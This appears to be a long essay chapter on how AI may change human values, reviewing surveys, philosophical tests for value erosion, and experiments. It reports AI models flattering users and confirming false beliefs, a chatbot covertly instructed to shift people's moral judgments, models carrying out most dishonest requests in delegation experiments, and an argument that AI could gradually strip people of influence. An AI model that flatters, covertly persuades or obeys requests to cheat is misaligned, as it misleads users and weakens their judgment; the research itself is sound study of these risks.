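Concern about AI varies between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. The question did not cover what people were afraid of losing, but another Pew survey that year did so for Americans. Half of them expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected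 it to make them better. Slightly more than half thought it would harm people's ability to think creatively.

In 2026, Anthropic published a much larger interview study of about 81,000 users of its assistant, Claude, in 159 countries. They worried most often about unreliable answers, followed by the loss of jobs and of control over their own lives. About one in six feared that their own thinking would weaken. These worries resemble Nussbaum's and Vallor's concerns about judgment and choice, and people in many countries raised them independently. But everyone in the study already used Claude, and an AI conducted the interviews, so the study left out people who avoid AI because of what they fear losing.

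### Whose values language models express

A company could use surveys like these to decide how its assistant should behave in different countries. Early tests suggested that assistants' default answers reflected the values of a narrower range of places. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, all released since 2020, ten questions from international values surveys on subjects such as trust, religion and respect for authority. They compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to those of people there for 71% to 81% of the countries.

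In 2025 Ariba Khan and colleagues questioned whether such tests measure anything stable. They found that a model's apparent cultural values changed with the format of the questions. A model that resembled a country on some issues did not reliably resemble it on others, and telling a model to adopt a culture's outlook had erratic effects. A questionnaire that works fairly well with human respondents may therefore reveal little about how a model will treat people. A more useful test would have users ask in both Yoruba and English for advice about an ageing father, and compare the advice they get.

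### What agreement would prove

The strongest evidence is that people in very different societies recognise many of the same values. There is also good evidence that they rank these values similarly on average, at least among people used to questionnaires, with a large exception in Africa. There is much less evidence that they apply the values in similar ways, and none of these studies shows worldwide agreement about what a companion robot may replace.

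Even perfect agreement would not prove a value right. Curry and colleagues cite records in which 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by a victim's relatives, but acceptance by the other 78 would not justify blood feuds. Their theory suggests why agreement can mislead. If people approve of deference because it helped their ancestors avoid fights, they will tend to approve of it whether or not their superiors deserve it. Most of the Moral Machine's visitors wanted to save the young first, but a German government commission had said in 2017 that self-driving cars must not choose victims by age. The commission's rule fits equal dignity better than the visitors' preference does.

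Disagreement doesn't prove a value wrong either. One side may have its facts wrong, as M did about the Vietnamese mothers, or may gain from its answer, like the worker who favoured the split that paid him more. The same value can also require different things in different places. A daughter may owe her father money where there are no pensions, but mainly visits if he has a good one.

Agreement is better evidence if people reached it independently, but societies have always borrowed from one another. Schwartz and Bardi tested for borrowing and found that, outside Africa, nations were hardly more similar to their neighbours than to the rest of the world. That counts against borrowing between neighbours, but not against influences that had spread everywhere, such as the modern schooling that all the teachers and students they surveyed had received. AI may become another such influence. If people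 in a hundred countries use the same few assistants to draft letters and settle quarrels, later surveys may find more agreement that is weaker evidence because people didn't reach it independently.

Governments need agreement for a more practical reason. A ban on voice fraud works only if police will act in the country where the fraudster lives, and they are more likely to act if people there also think the fraud is wrong. An overlapping consensus on what to forbid is enough for that. A protection still applies when many of the people affected reject it, but it is harder for officials to enforce.

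## How to tell the erosion of a value from ordinary change

A survey can show that people's values have changed, but not whether they have lost anything. Values have always changed with technology, and some of those changes involved losses that people accept. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because people who rely on it will stop using their memories. The king was partly right, since few people now know long poems by heart, but hardly anyone would give up reading to get that skill back. Other changes were clear gains. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) cites research suggesting that laptops moved children in Ethiopia towards greater equality between the sexes. Calling every change an erosion would mean regretting that gain as well. But accepting every change as ordinary would overlook real losses, such as when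 a widow can no longer tell which of her friends took the time to think about her husband because AI may have written their condolence letters.

### How technology changes morality

Philosophers use the term technomoral change for changes in moral beliefs and practices that a technology brings about. The term covers what people believe to be right, which may differ from what is right. Religion, law and money usually contribute to these changes as well.

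Some technologies change the decisions people face. Once ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, doctors could preserve organs for transplant, and they had to decide whether they were allowed to. Other technologies reduce the drawbacks of an existing option. A couple who have sex for a year without contraception have about an 85% chance of pregnancy, and reliable contraception cuts it to less than 5%. As the risk fell, so did disapproval of sex before marriage. Some unmarried couples had children anyway, and as these families became more common, the stigma on them weakened too, without anyone planning it.

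Technology also changes what people expect of one another. Email let colleagues reply at any hour, and many employers came to expect it. Washing machines saved hours of work, but some scholars argue that families then wanted cleaner clothes and women did the extra washing. Technology can also shift power. American car buyers who could compare prices online no longer had to trust the salesman, and salesmen became more honest. Technology changes what people notice, too. Ultrasound let parents see a fetus as a separate being, which made some of them more certain that it deserved protection and led others to think of it as a patient.

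People often need new concepts before they can respond to a change. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* gives "brain death" as an example. Without that concept, a surgeon who removed the heart of a patient on a ventilator would have counted as killing the patient.

Van de Poel and two colleagues examined the pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death, and attributed much of the disruption to moral uncertainty. People who no longer know which rules apply tend to argue about it. But Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms, notes that a change in values can also become routine with little public debate. Machine-drafted condolence letters could easily spread this way, and a change that nobody argued about is easy to mistake for an ordinary one.

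According to van de Poel, a change in values may be progress, regress or morally neutral, and sometimes people are too uncertain to say which. Uncertainty is common with new technology because people lack the experience to judge it. The direct method is to compare the old and new values with the correct ones, but people who disagree about a change usually disagree about which values are correct. Another approach is to examine how the change came about and what it does to people's judgment. This doesn't require agreement on the correct values, just as a court can cancel a contract that someone signed at gunpoint without deciding whether the price was fair.

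### Endorsement and its limits

An obvious test is whether people would endorse a change if they understood its cause. Suppose a woman has begun to find her sister's company tiring. If she learned that a year with an app that always agreed with her had worn down her patience, she might be dismayed and want her patience back. If the cause was her sister's habit of borrowing money, she would probably think her irritation reasonable. People who disagree about values can all use this test, because each person judges by their own. The test also doesn't reject a change just because its cause was mundane. A man who learns that his tolerance of unmarried couples is largely due to the contraceptive pill can still endorse that tolerance.

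The test resembles theories that van de Poel discusses, which identify values with what people would want if fully informed, or with what they want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving, so on the second theory the craving is not one of his values. But people can want to have bad desires. A bigot may be content with his bigotry and grateful to the website that taught it to him.

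Van de Poel also reports a result from the philosopher Graham Oddie. If people who care about one another each adjust their desires to take account of everyone else's, they can end up wanting the same things. But if one person in the group cares only about himself, the others may adjust until they all want what he wants, and everyone would then endorse the outcome.

It also matters whether people are asked before or after a change. Many people in 1950 would have condemned things their grandchildren approve of, and a society that consulted only the older generation would have blocked a lot of moral progress. But consulting only the younger generation would mean approving anything that succeeds in changing people's minds.

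Adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get, make this worse. The social theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the bus driver's daughter stopped visiting, he might conclude within a year that he had never much liked visitors. Understanding the cause might not make him want visitors again, because the change has altered the standard he judges by.

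Wanting less is not always a bad sign. Elster distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as a monk might. A preference is more suspicious if it appeared only after the option was gone and the person didn't deliberately cultivate it. A better test is to restore the option and then ask what the person prefers. If the daughter came every Sunday for three months and her father still preferred the robot, his preference would deserve much more respect.

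That works only while people can still experience both ways of living. Van de Poel describes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people mostly form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another. Other studies suggest that adults' values can also shift, for example after a financial crisis. To the extent that Inglehart is right, a society could lose a value without any of its members changing their minds.

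Companies may also cause the adaptation. In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) discuss an experiment in which Facebook secretly showed some users fewer positive or fewer negative posts from their friends. The users' own posts shifted very slightly to match. Most critics objected that Facebook hadn't asked the users' permission. Frischmann and Selinger reply that permission might not solve the problem, because a platform can shape the preferences people use to decide whether to agree. They imagine Facebook managing people's emotions through their homes and cars. Even if a user first agreed to this freely, the system could have produced every later agreement.

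They acknowledge that novelists also try to stir people's emotions. They think the main differences are scale, how closely a platform can tailor its influence to each person, and that the platform surrounds that person, whereas a reader can close a book.

### Noticing the change and going back

Another test is whether people can still notice a change and reverse it. Frischmann and Selinger want to preserve the "freedom to be off", a realistic chance to live some of one's life outside systems that monitor and steer people. Their later chapter, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), argues that people need this freedom to pursue their different and reasonable ideas of a good life.

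The expectation that employees answer work email late at night does fairly well on this test. Employees noticed it and complained, and some countries restricted managers' messages outside working hours. An expectation is less worrying if people can identify it and push back than if they can't remember acquiring it.

But one person may be able to reverse a change even when the group cannot. Any of the widow's friends can return to pen and paper tonight, but his letter will look like the rest until most of the other friends do the same.

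Van de Poel describes how everyone in a group may privately reject a norm but follow it because each person thinks the others accept it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso found low support for female genital cutting although the practice was widespread. In a much less serious case, the widow's friends might all dislike machine-drafted condolences but keep sending them for fear that a plain note would look careless. They could stop if they told one another what they think.

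Irreversibility is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before a change happens, but it is weak evidence that a value has eroded. Some good changes are permanent, or are meant to be. Abolitionists wanted slavery to end permanently, and a literate adult cannot decide to see print as meaningless marks. A change that people could easily reverse may also do a lot of harm before they do so.

### Losing the means to judge

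A change may also remove an ability that people need to judge it. Moral deskilling could have this effect, as with the judge who no longer knows whether her bail program is fair. If people lose the ability to tell flattery from honest advice, their satisfaction with a flattering adviser stops being evidence that he is any good.

Checking what people can still do is the best available answer to the problem of adaptive preferences, because it does not depend on what they say they want. Investigators can check whether someone still notices when another person is hurt, can imagine living differently, and can follow an argument against her own side. They should also find out whether she still talks to anyone who disagrees with her. A friend can often correct a bad judgment, so a person with weakened judgment is in much more danger if she is also isolated.

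The capacity test misses losses that leave people's judgment intact. When a language dies, the last speakers' grandchildren may reason as well as anyone in the language they grew up with, but they have still lost its songs and jokes. The widow, too, understands exactly what has happened to her letters. This test alone therefore can't define erosion, but the changes it detects are the most dangerous, because people who lose the means to judge a mistake are unlikely to correct it.

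### Influence that has to stay hidden

Under Kant's formula, it is wrong for a companion app to sound hurt because the trick works only while the customer doesn't recognise it. The same test applies to influence that changes people's values over several years. If a news service could make its readers angrier at their neighbours only by hiding how it chose their stories, it could not claim to have persuaded them.

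People can apply this test only to practices they know about. Frischmann and Selinger point out that the public learned of Facebook's experiment only because the company published the results. Outside researchers and inspectors therefore need access to information about how such systems work.

The test is too strict in some cases. Tact can depend on secrecy, as when a host who is kind to a tedious uncle relies on his not knowing how she feels. Van de Poel also discusses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's suggestion that people would probably give up their values if they saw them as mere preferences or as devices that serve a social function. If she is right, learning where a value came from could weaken it even if nobody had deceived anyone. Secrecy is worse when it lets one person profit at another's expense.

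In other cases the concealment test is too lenient, because a value can erode in full view. Everyone at a family dinner can see the phones on the table and knows roughly why the conversation keeps stopping. The test works well for identifying someone who has done wrong, so it is more useful for detecting the violation of a value than its erosion.

### Behaving like a simple machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. In *Human-focused Turing tests*, Frischmann (2014) proposed reversing the test to check whether technology has made people hard to distinguish from machines. He suggested examining people's arithmetic, production of random numbers, common sense and rationality.

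Frischmann and Selinger developed this into a two-step procedure. An observer first checks whether people in a particular setting behave like a simple machine, programmed and fully predictable. If they do, the observer then considers whether this matters and what in the setting caused it. For example, most people click "I agree" on an online contract as soon as they see it, so an observer watching only the clicks could not tell these people from a very short program. The second step would be to ask what agreement is for, and whether people who click this way all day become less careful about agreeing to other things. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that platforms designed to maximise clicks train people to behave like this.

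The second step is necessary because acting like a machine is often harmless or even useful. Rowers, for example, train for years to move in time with one another. Frischmann and Selinger accept that being able to act without thinking may be a gain. But they also worry that an environment that nudged everyone into perfect rationality might make people more like machines while appearing to improve them, because impulse and emotion are part of being human.

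Observers can run the first step without relying on people's accounts of what they want, which is an advantage over the endorsement test. But language models have made this step harder to apply. A man who copies a chatbot's messages will seem witty and unpredictable to anyone who reads them. To apply the step to him, an observer has to watch him at his desk as he pastes in a question, copies the answer and presses send.

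### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, researchers applied a test of this general kind on a large scale. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for situational disempowerment, which a person suffers to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
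2. her value judgments are not true to her own values;
3. her actions do not fit her values.

In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the site is poor scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Or she might know the facts but give in to pressure, without realising it, to put economic needs first. In a third case, she knows the facts and cares about the forest, but is short of time and asks the assistant to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, only her action is out of line with her values.

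The definition is close to the endorsement test because both measure people against their own values. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. An assistant could therefore disempower a user even if it replaced her values with better ones. A Confucian, who expects people to learn their values from parents and teachers, might find this too individualistic. But the researchers do not treat deference as a fault in itself, and give the example of children who rightly defer to their parents.

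They also distinguish disempowerment from deskilling. The woman in the forest example can still write her own comment, but one bad draft can misrepresent her. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. Losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. That exception brings the researchers' view close to the capacity test.

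Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so he could easily mislead the patient, though he may never do so.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because on a four-level scale a rating of "moderate" is within one level of every rating except "none".

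Severe potential was rare, and its most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. In conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind, the assistant flattered users by confirming what they already believed, including elaborate stories about persecution, more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did.

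Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked repeatedly what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies as written. In some of these conversations, the assistant also told them how many hours to wait before sending.

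In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, which is a reason to be careful about relying on endorsement. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average where they had sent a message or done something else that did not fit their values. The researchers often identified those actions by the regret users expressed, so the low ratings are partly to be expected. Even so, the pattern suggests that people disapprove of being led astray mainly when they realize it has happened.

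The researchers found much less evidence of actual harm. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and of having acted against their values in about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent messages the assistant drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably stopped being her own. They think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. The figures also provide little evidence about erosion, because the study looked at individual conversations and did not follow anyone over time.

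Sharma and McCain, who led the study, worked at Anthropic, and they used the company's Claude models to rate Claude's conversations. The results are unflattering to the company, which makes it less likely that the researchers deliberately softened them, but a model could overlook faults that it tends to commit itself. The team published its rating instructions so that others could repeat the work on other assistants.

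### The man who never writes his own apologies

Suppose an electrician often lets his friends down. He cancels dinners, forgets birthdays, and once repeated a friend's secret. For two years an AI assistant has written all his apologies. He pastes in the friend's angry message, copies the reply and sends it. Quarrels that used to last for weeks now end in a day.

He passes the endorsement test easily. He knows how the apologies get written and is glad of it, because he used to qualify his own with a "but". His preference might be adaptive, though. Perhaps he used to want his friends to forgive him, and now wants only for the quarrel to stop because that is what the assistant reliably provides. He could find out by writing the next few apologies himself and then deciding which way he prefers.

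He fails the concealment test, because many of his friends would think less of the message if he added a line saying that an assistant had written it. The two tests give different results because one depends on his judgment and the other on his friends'. He approves of the arrangement knowing everything about it, but his friends have had no chance to object because they don't know about it. A friend who knew that he was dyslexic might not mind.

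He can reverse the change by writing his own apologies from tonight, although his friends have grown used to graceful ones and may find his first clumsy one grudging. An observer applying the machine test would find him very predictable, since he answers each complaint with a copied apology. The second step is to ask whether this matters. Frischmann and Selinger suggest thinking about a compliment from one's partner, and whether all that counts is that pleasant words cause a pleasant feeling. If that is all his friends want from an apology, a program can supply it, but most of them probably also want him to have been troubled by what he did.

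Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, he may not be disempowered. If he is sorry and the message says so, his action fits his values. They would probably still rate his conversations as having moderate potential for disempowerment, because he regularly hands over actions that matter. A severe rating would require him to hand over many decisions in several areas of life.

The result of the capacity test depends on how he uses the assistant. To apologise, he has to work out what he did wrong and then find words for it. If he tells the assistant that he betrayed a confidence and why that hurt, and asks only for help with the wording, he is still making the moral judgment himself. If he pastes in the complaint and lets the assistant identify the fault, he may slowly lose the ability to see it for himself. He needs that ability to tell whether his friendships are going well, so losing it would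 make his contentment with the arrangement less informative.

The capacity test should therefore count for more than his approval in deciding whether something in him is eroding. It also separates the loss of judgment from concealment, which needs a different remedy. Telling his friends would end the concealment but would not restore his judgment. If he does the thinking himself but hides the help, his friends already have a complaint against him, even though his judgment has not declined.

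If all the electrician's friends did the same, each might keep the ability to see his own faults and be happy with his assistant. But an apology would no longer show that the sender had thought about what he did, and none of them could restore that alone by writing his own. The reversibility test detects this loss, which the capacity test misses, but only if it is applied to the whole group and not just the electrician. A dozen friends could reverse the change by agreeing to apologise only in person, which would be much harder for a whole country.

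## What experiments show about AI's effects on values and relationships

Transcripts like those in *Who's in Charge?* show what people told an assistant, but they can't show what those people would have thought without it. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots and compare the groups. Most experiments so far are short, and many participants are Americans who signed up on a survey website.

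### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change how wrong people think an act is. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5, raise any rating below 5, and pick a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated the events a third time about two weeks later.

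When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but this result comes from only 26 people because many participants had given no rating below 5. Ratings of the control events barely changed, going from 5.6 to 5.5 and then 5.4.

Much of this pattern could appear without any persuasion, because people's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next. A student who gives the promotion an 8 when she is annoyed with her own boss will probably give a lower number next time, and someone who gives an unusually low number will probably go higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The average rating for the control events started near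 the middle, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out and hide this drift.

Teng and colleagues anticipated the objection. They split the control events into those a participant had first rated above 5 and below 5, and compared each set with the events whose ratings the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings of the discussed events changed and ratings of both sets of control events did not, which answers the objection well for the immediate effect.

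Their answer is weaker for the effect after two weeks. They compared the second rating with the third and found that the discussed events held steady while the control events that had started above 5 fell. They attribute that fall to regression to the mean. To show that the persuasion lasted, they would need to compare the first rating with the third, but they do not report that comparison for the control events split by starting rating. By the third rating, the scores for those control events may have fallen as far as those for the discussed events. A new experiment could avoid the problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every event.

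A lasting effect would not be surprising. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than that of other people, because an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. Their own experiment included no human persuaders, so it cannot support that comparison.

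The title also overstates what the experiment measured. Participants judged particular cases, and someone can judge one manager less harshly while still thinking nepotism is wrong. The chatbot had only a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment they wanted. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because they found the persuasive and harmless chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it likeable and convincing.

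### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Few companies would instruct an assistant to change people's views on nepotism, but flattery is a more realistic worry because users reward it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven AI models available in 2025 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

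The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of one of these posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. In letters to the other person, half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. The flattering replies had the same effect when the researchers said a human had written them. Participants also thought the flattering replies were better.

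These figures probably overstate what flattery does by itself. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a 2025 preprint of the paper. The gap between the groups therefore reflects the effects of both flattery and harsh criticism. The researchers explain that they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always bad. A woman who has spent years apologising to a bullying sister may be better off apologising less.

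In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot twelve times over three weeks, or to use none. A second program removed approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. But they spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions.

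The researchers' analysis suggests that comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot lowered participants' satisfaction. Those with the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by people than by the chatbot, while those with the flattering one felt almost equally understood by both. This supports the Center for Humane Technology's claim about constant agreement, but the difference is a fifth of a point after three weeks. The people who used no chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results can't show whether a neutral chatbot is better or worse than none.

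In a further experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. This result fits the suspicion that scolding produced some of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though the two teams measured different things.

Warning people about flattery may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a reminder that it was AI, and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without a statement of the harm it can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Letting people choose between chatbots may not help either. When Ibrahim and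 colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best.

AI can also help people settle disputes when designed to do so. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people played a seller in a dispute with a buyer played by another AI. The buyer mainly wanted a refund but also cared about an apology. Some participants had an AI mediator that could step in when the messages turned hostile. The paper reports that AI mediators calmed emotions and improved the outcome. Because only one side was human, the experiment could not show whether mediation would leave two people on better terms.

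### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments on whether people will let a machine cheat for them. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it, using one of three ways to instruct it.

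| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Entered each result themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from a lie without telling the program to lie. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among those who delegated. The researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. That is a strict standard for someone who moved the dial by one notch, but the pattern held when they measured how much people overreported. The most anyone could earn was 60 cents, so the results may not apply to decisions with serious consequences.

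When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from a machine as from a human assistant. In a game where a 35% tax on their earnings went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 83% of their income and human assistants to declare 85%. The assistants differed more in how often they obeyed. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest requests, even though refusing cost them money, while four AI models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Newer models may refuse more often, but the comparison shows that replacing a clerk with a program can remove someone who would have refused a dishonest request.

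The experiments do not show that delegation made anyone value honesty less. In the later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The dial made it easier to avoid thinking about a choice that most people make honestly when they have to face it. Someone who used such a dial every day for years might come to care less about honesty, but nobody has tested this.

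Delegating decisions to artificial agents can also make people more generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members must together contribute enough or risk losing what they have kept. Deciding in advance may help, because a player then can't hold back at the last minute in the hope that others will contribute. The same paper cites less encouraging research, including an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

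### Companions and loneliness

Trials of companion chatbots have found less benefit than some companies claim when they advertise a cure for loneliness, and less harm than critics expect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had more effect on their interactions with people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

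This is useful evidence against large effects in either direction, but the trial was too small to rule out modest ones. If each group had about 90 people, a simple comparison would have roughly a three in four chance of missing a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues reported that people's loneliness fell about as much after they talked to a companion chatbot as after they talked to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published a four-week trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers did not control how much anyone used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

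These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve an evening's loneliness without making someone less lonely a month later. But they are weak evidence about the bus driver, since most people in such trials are much younger than he is and chat for a few weeks on a phone. The main worry about his robot was that his daughter would stop visiting, and the trials follow only the person who uses the chatbot, not their family.

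### Writing that sounds more American

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about their favourite food, a public figure they admired and a festival they celebrated, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused for a tenth of a second.

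The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and made the Indians write more like Americans. The suggestions affected what people chose to write about as well as their style. Indian participants described their own food and festivals more like a Western outsider might, for example by explaining things an Indian reader would already know. This fits the Western lean that Tao and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

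The comparison among Indians involved 36 people with suggestions and 24 without, all users of an English-language website. The experiment ended when they finished writing, so it can't show whether anyone thought differently about Diwali the next day or later wrote differently without the suggestions. But a change in writing matters even if the writers' own values stay the same, because other people read what they write and companies may later train new models on it.

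### Regard for other people

Weizenbaum feared that machine therapists would teach patients to see themselves as objects. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested a related idea in five experiments, reported in *AI-Induced Dehumanization*. Participants who learned about machines with social and emotional abilities saw the machines as more human and other people as less human. They also became more accepting of poor treatment of workers. The effect depended on the machines seeming similar enough to people to be grouped with them, and it did not appear when the machines' abilities were plainly unlike anything human.

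Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2020. In six studies, they found that thinking about robot workers made people more aware of what human beings have in common and less prejudiced against people of other races and nationalities.

The two findings are compatible. A machine can remind people of their shared humanity when they treat it as an outsider, but make being human seem less special when they treat it as one of the group. If so, a company that makes its chatbot as humanlike as possible is more likely to lower people's regard for one another than a company that lets its chatbot sound like a machine. However, both teams mostly measured reactions to descriptions, and years of living with a chatbot might have a different effect.

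AI can also improve people's opinions of particular opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports experiments in which Americans chatted with an AI instead of meeting a supporter of the other party. In one, 1,104 Democrats took part and 924 returned a week later. The paper also reports an effect at that point, but so many participants gave answers near the bottom of the warmth scale that the researchers had to switch to a rank-based method. Real Republicans may also be less patient than the AI, so a good test would be whether these Democrats got on better with a real Republican.

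### Losing influence without a takeover

Experiments on individuals cannot settle what would happen if whole institutions stopped needing people. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future this way even if no machine ever rebelled. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
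2. AI will become able to do most of what people do for these institutions, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to respond to them, and strikes, boycotts and votes will have less force.
4. Institutions shape one another, so the problem will spread. A company without workers, for example, can spend its profits on lobbying for more automation and on entertainment that makes automation attractive.
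5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, although nobody intended it and each step seemed sensible at the time.

Some governments that live on oil revenue depend little on their citizens' taxes, and many of them listen to their citizens less. A government that lived on taxes from automated companies might also listen to its citizens less.

The main objection is that people could use AI to prevent this. If assistants do what their users want, they can warn voters about what is happening and help them organise. People can also control institutions they don't work in, as shareholders do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an assistant loyal to one user does not solve a problem that everyone creates together. A factory owner who keeps her staff on her assistant's advice may go bankrupt when her rivals automate. Many people also own no shares, so they have no control as shareholders.

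The third step is the hardest to establish. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments treat them well because they vote, which suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have allies that a whole population without work would lack, because they have working children and most workers expect to grow old. A chatbot trial can't show how much of people's influence comes from their usefulness, so that question is one for historians and economists.

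### A moral machine that rewards selfishness

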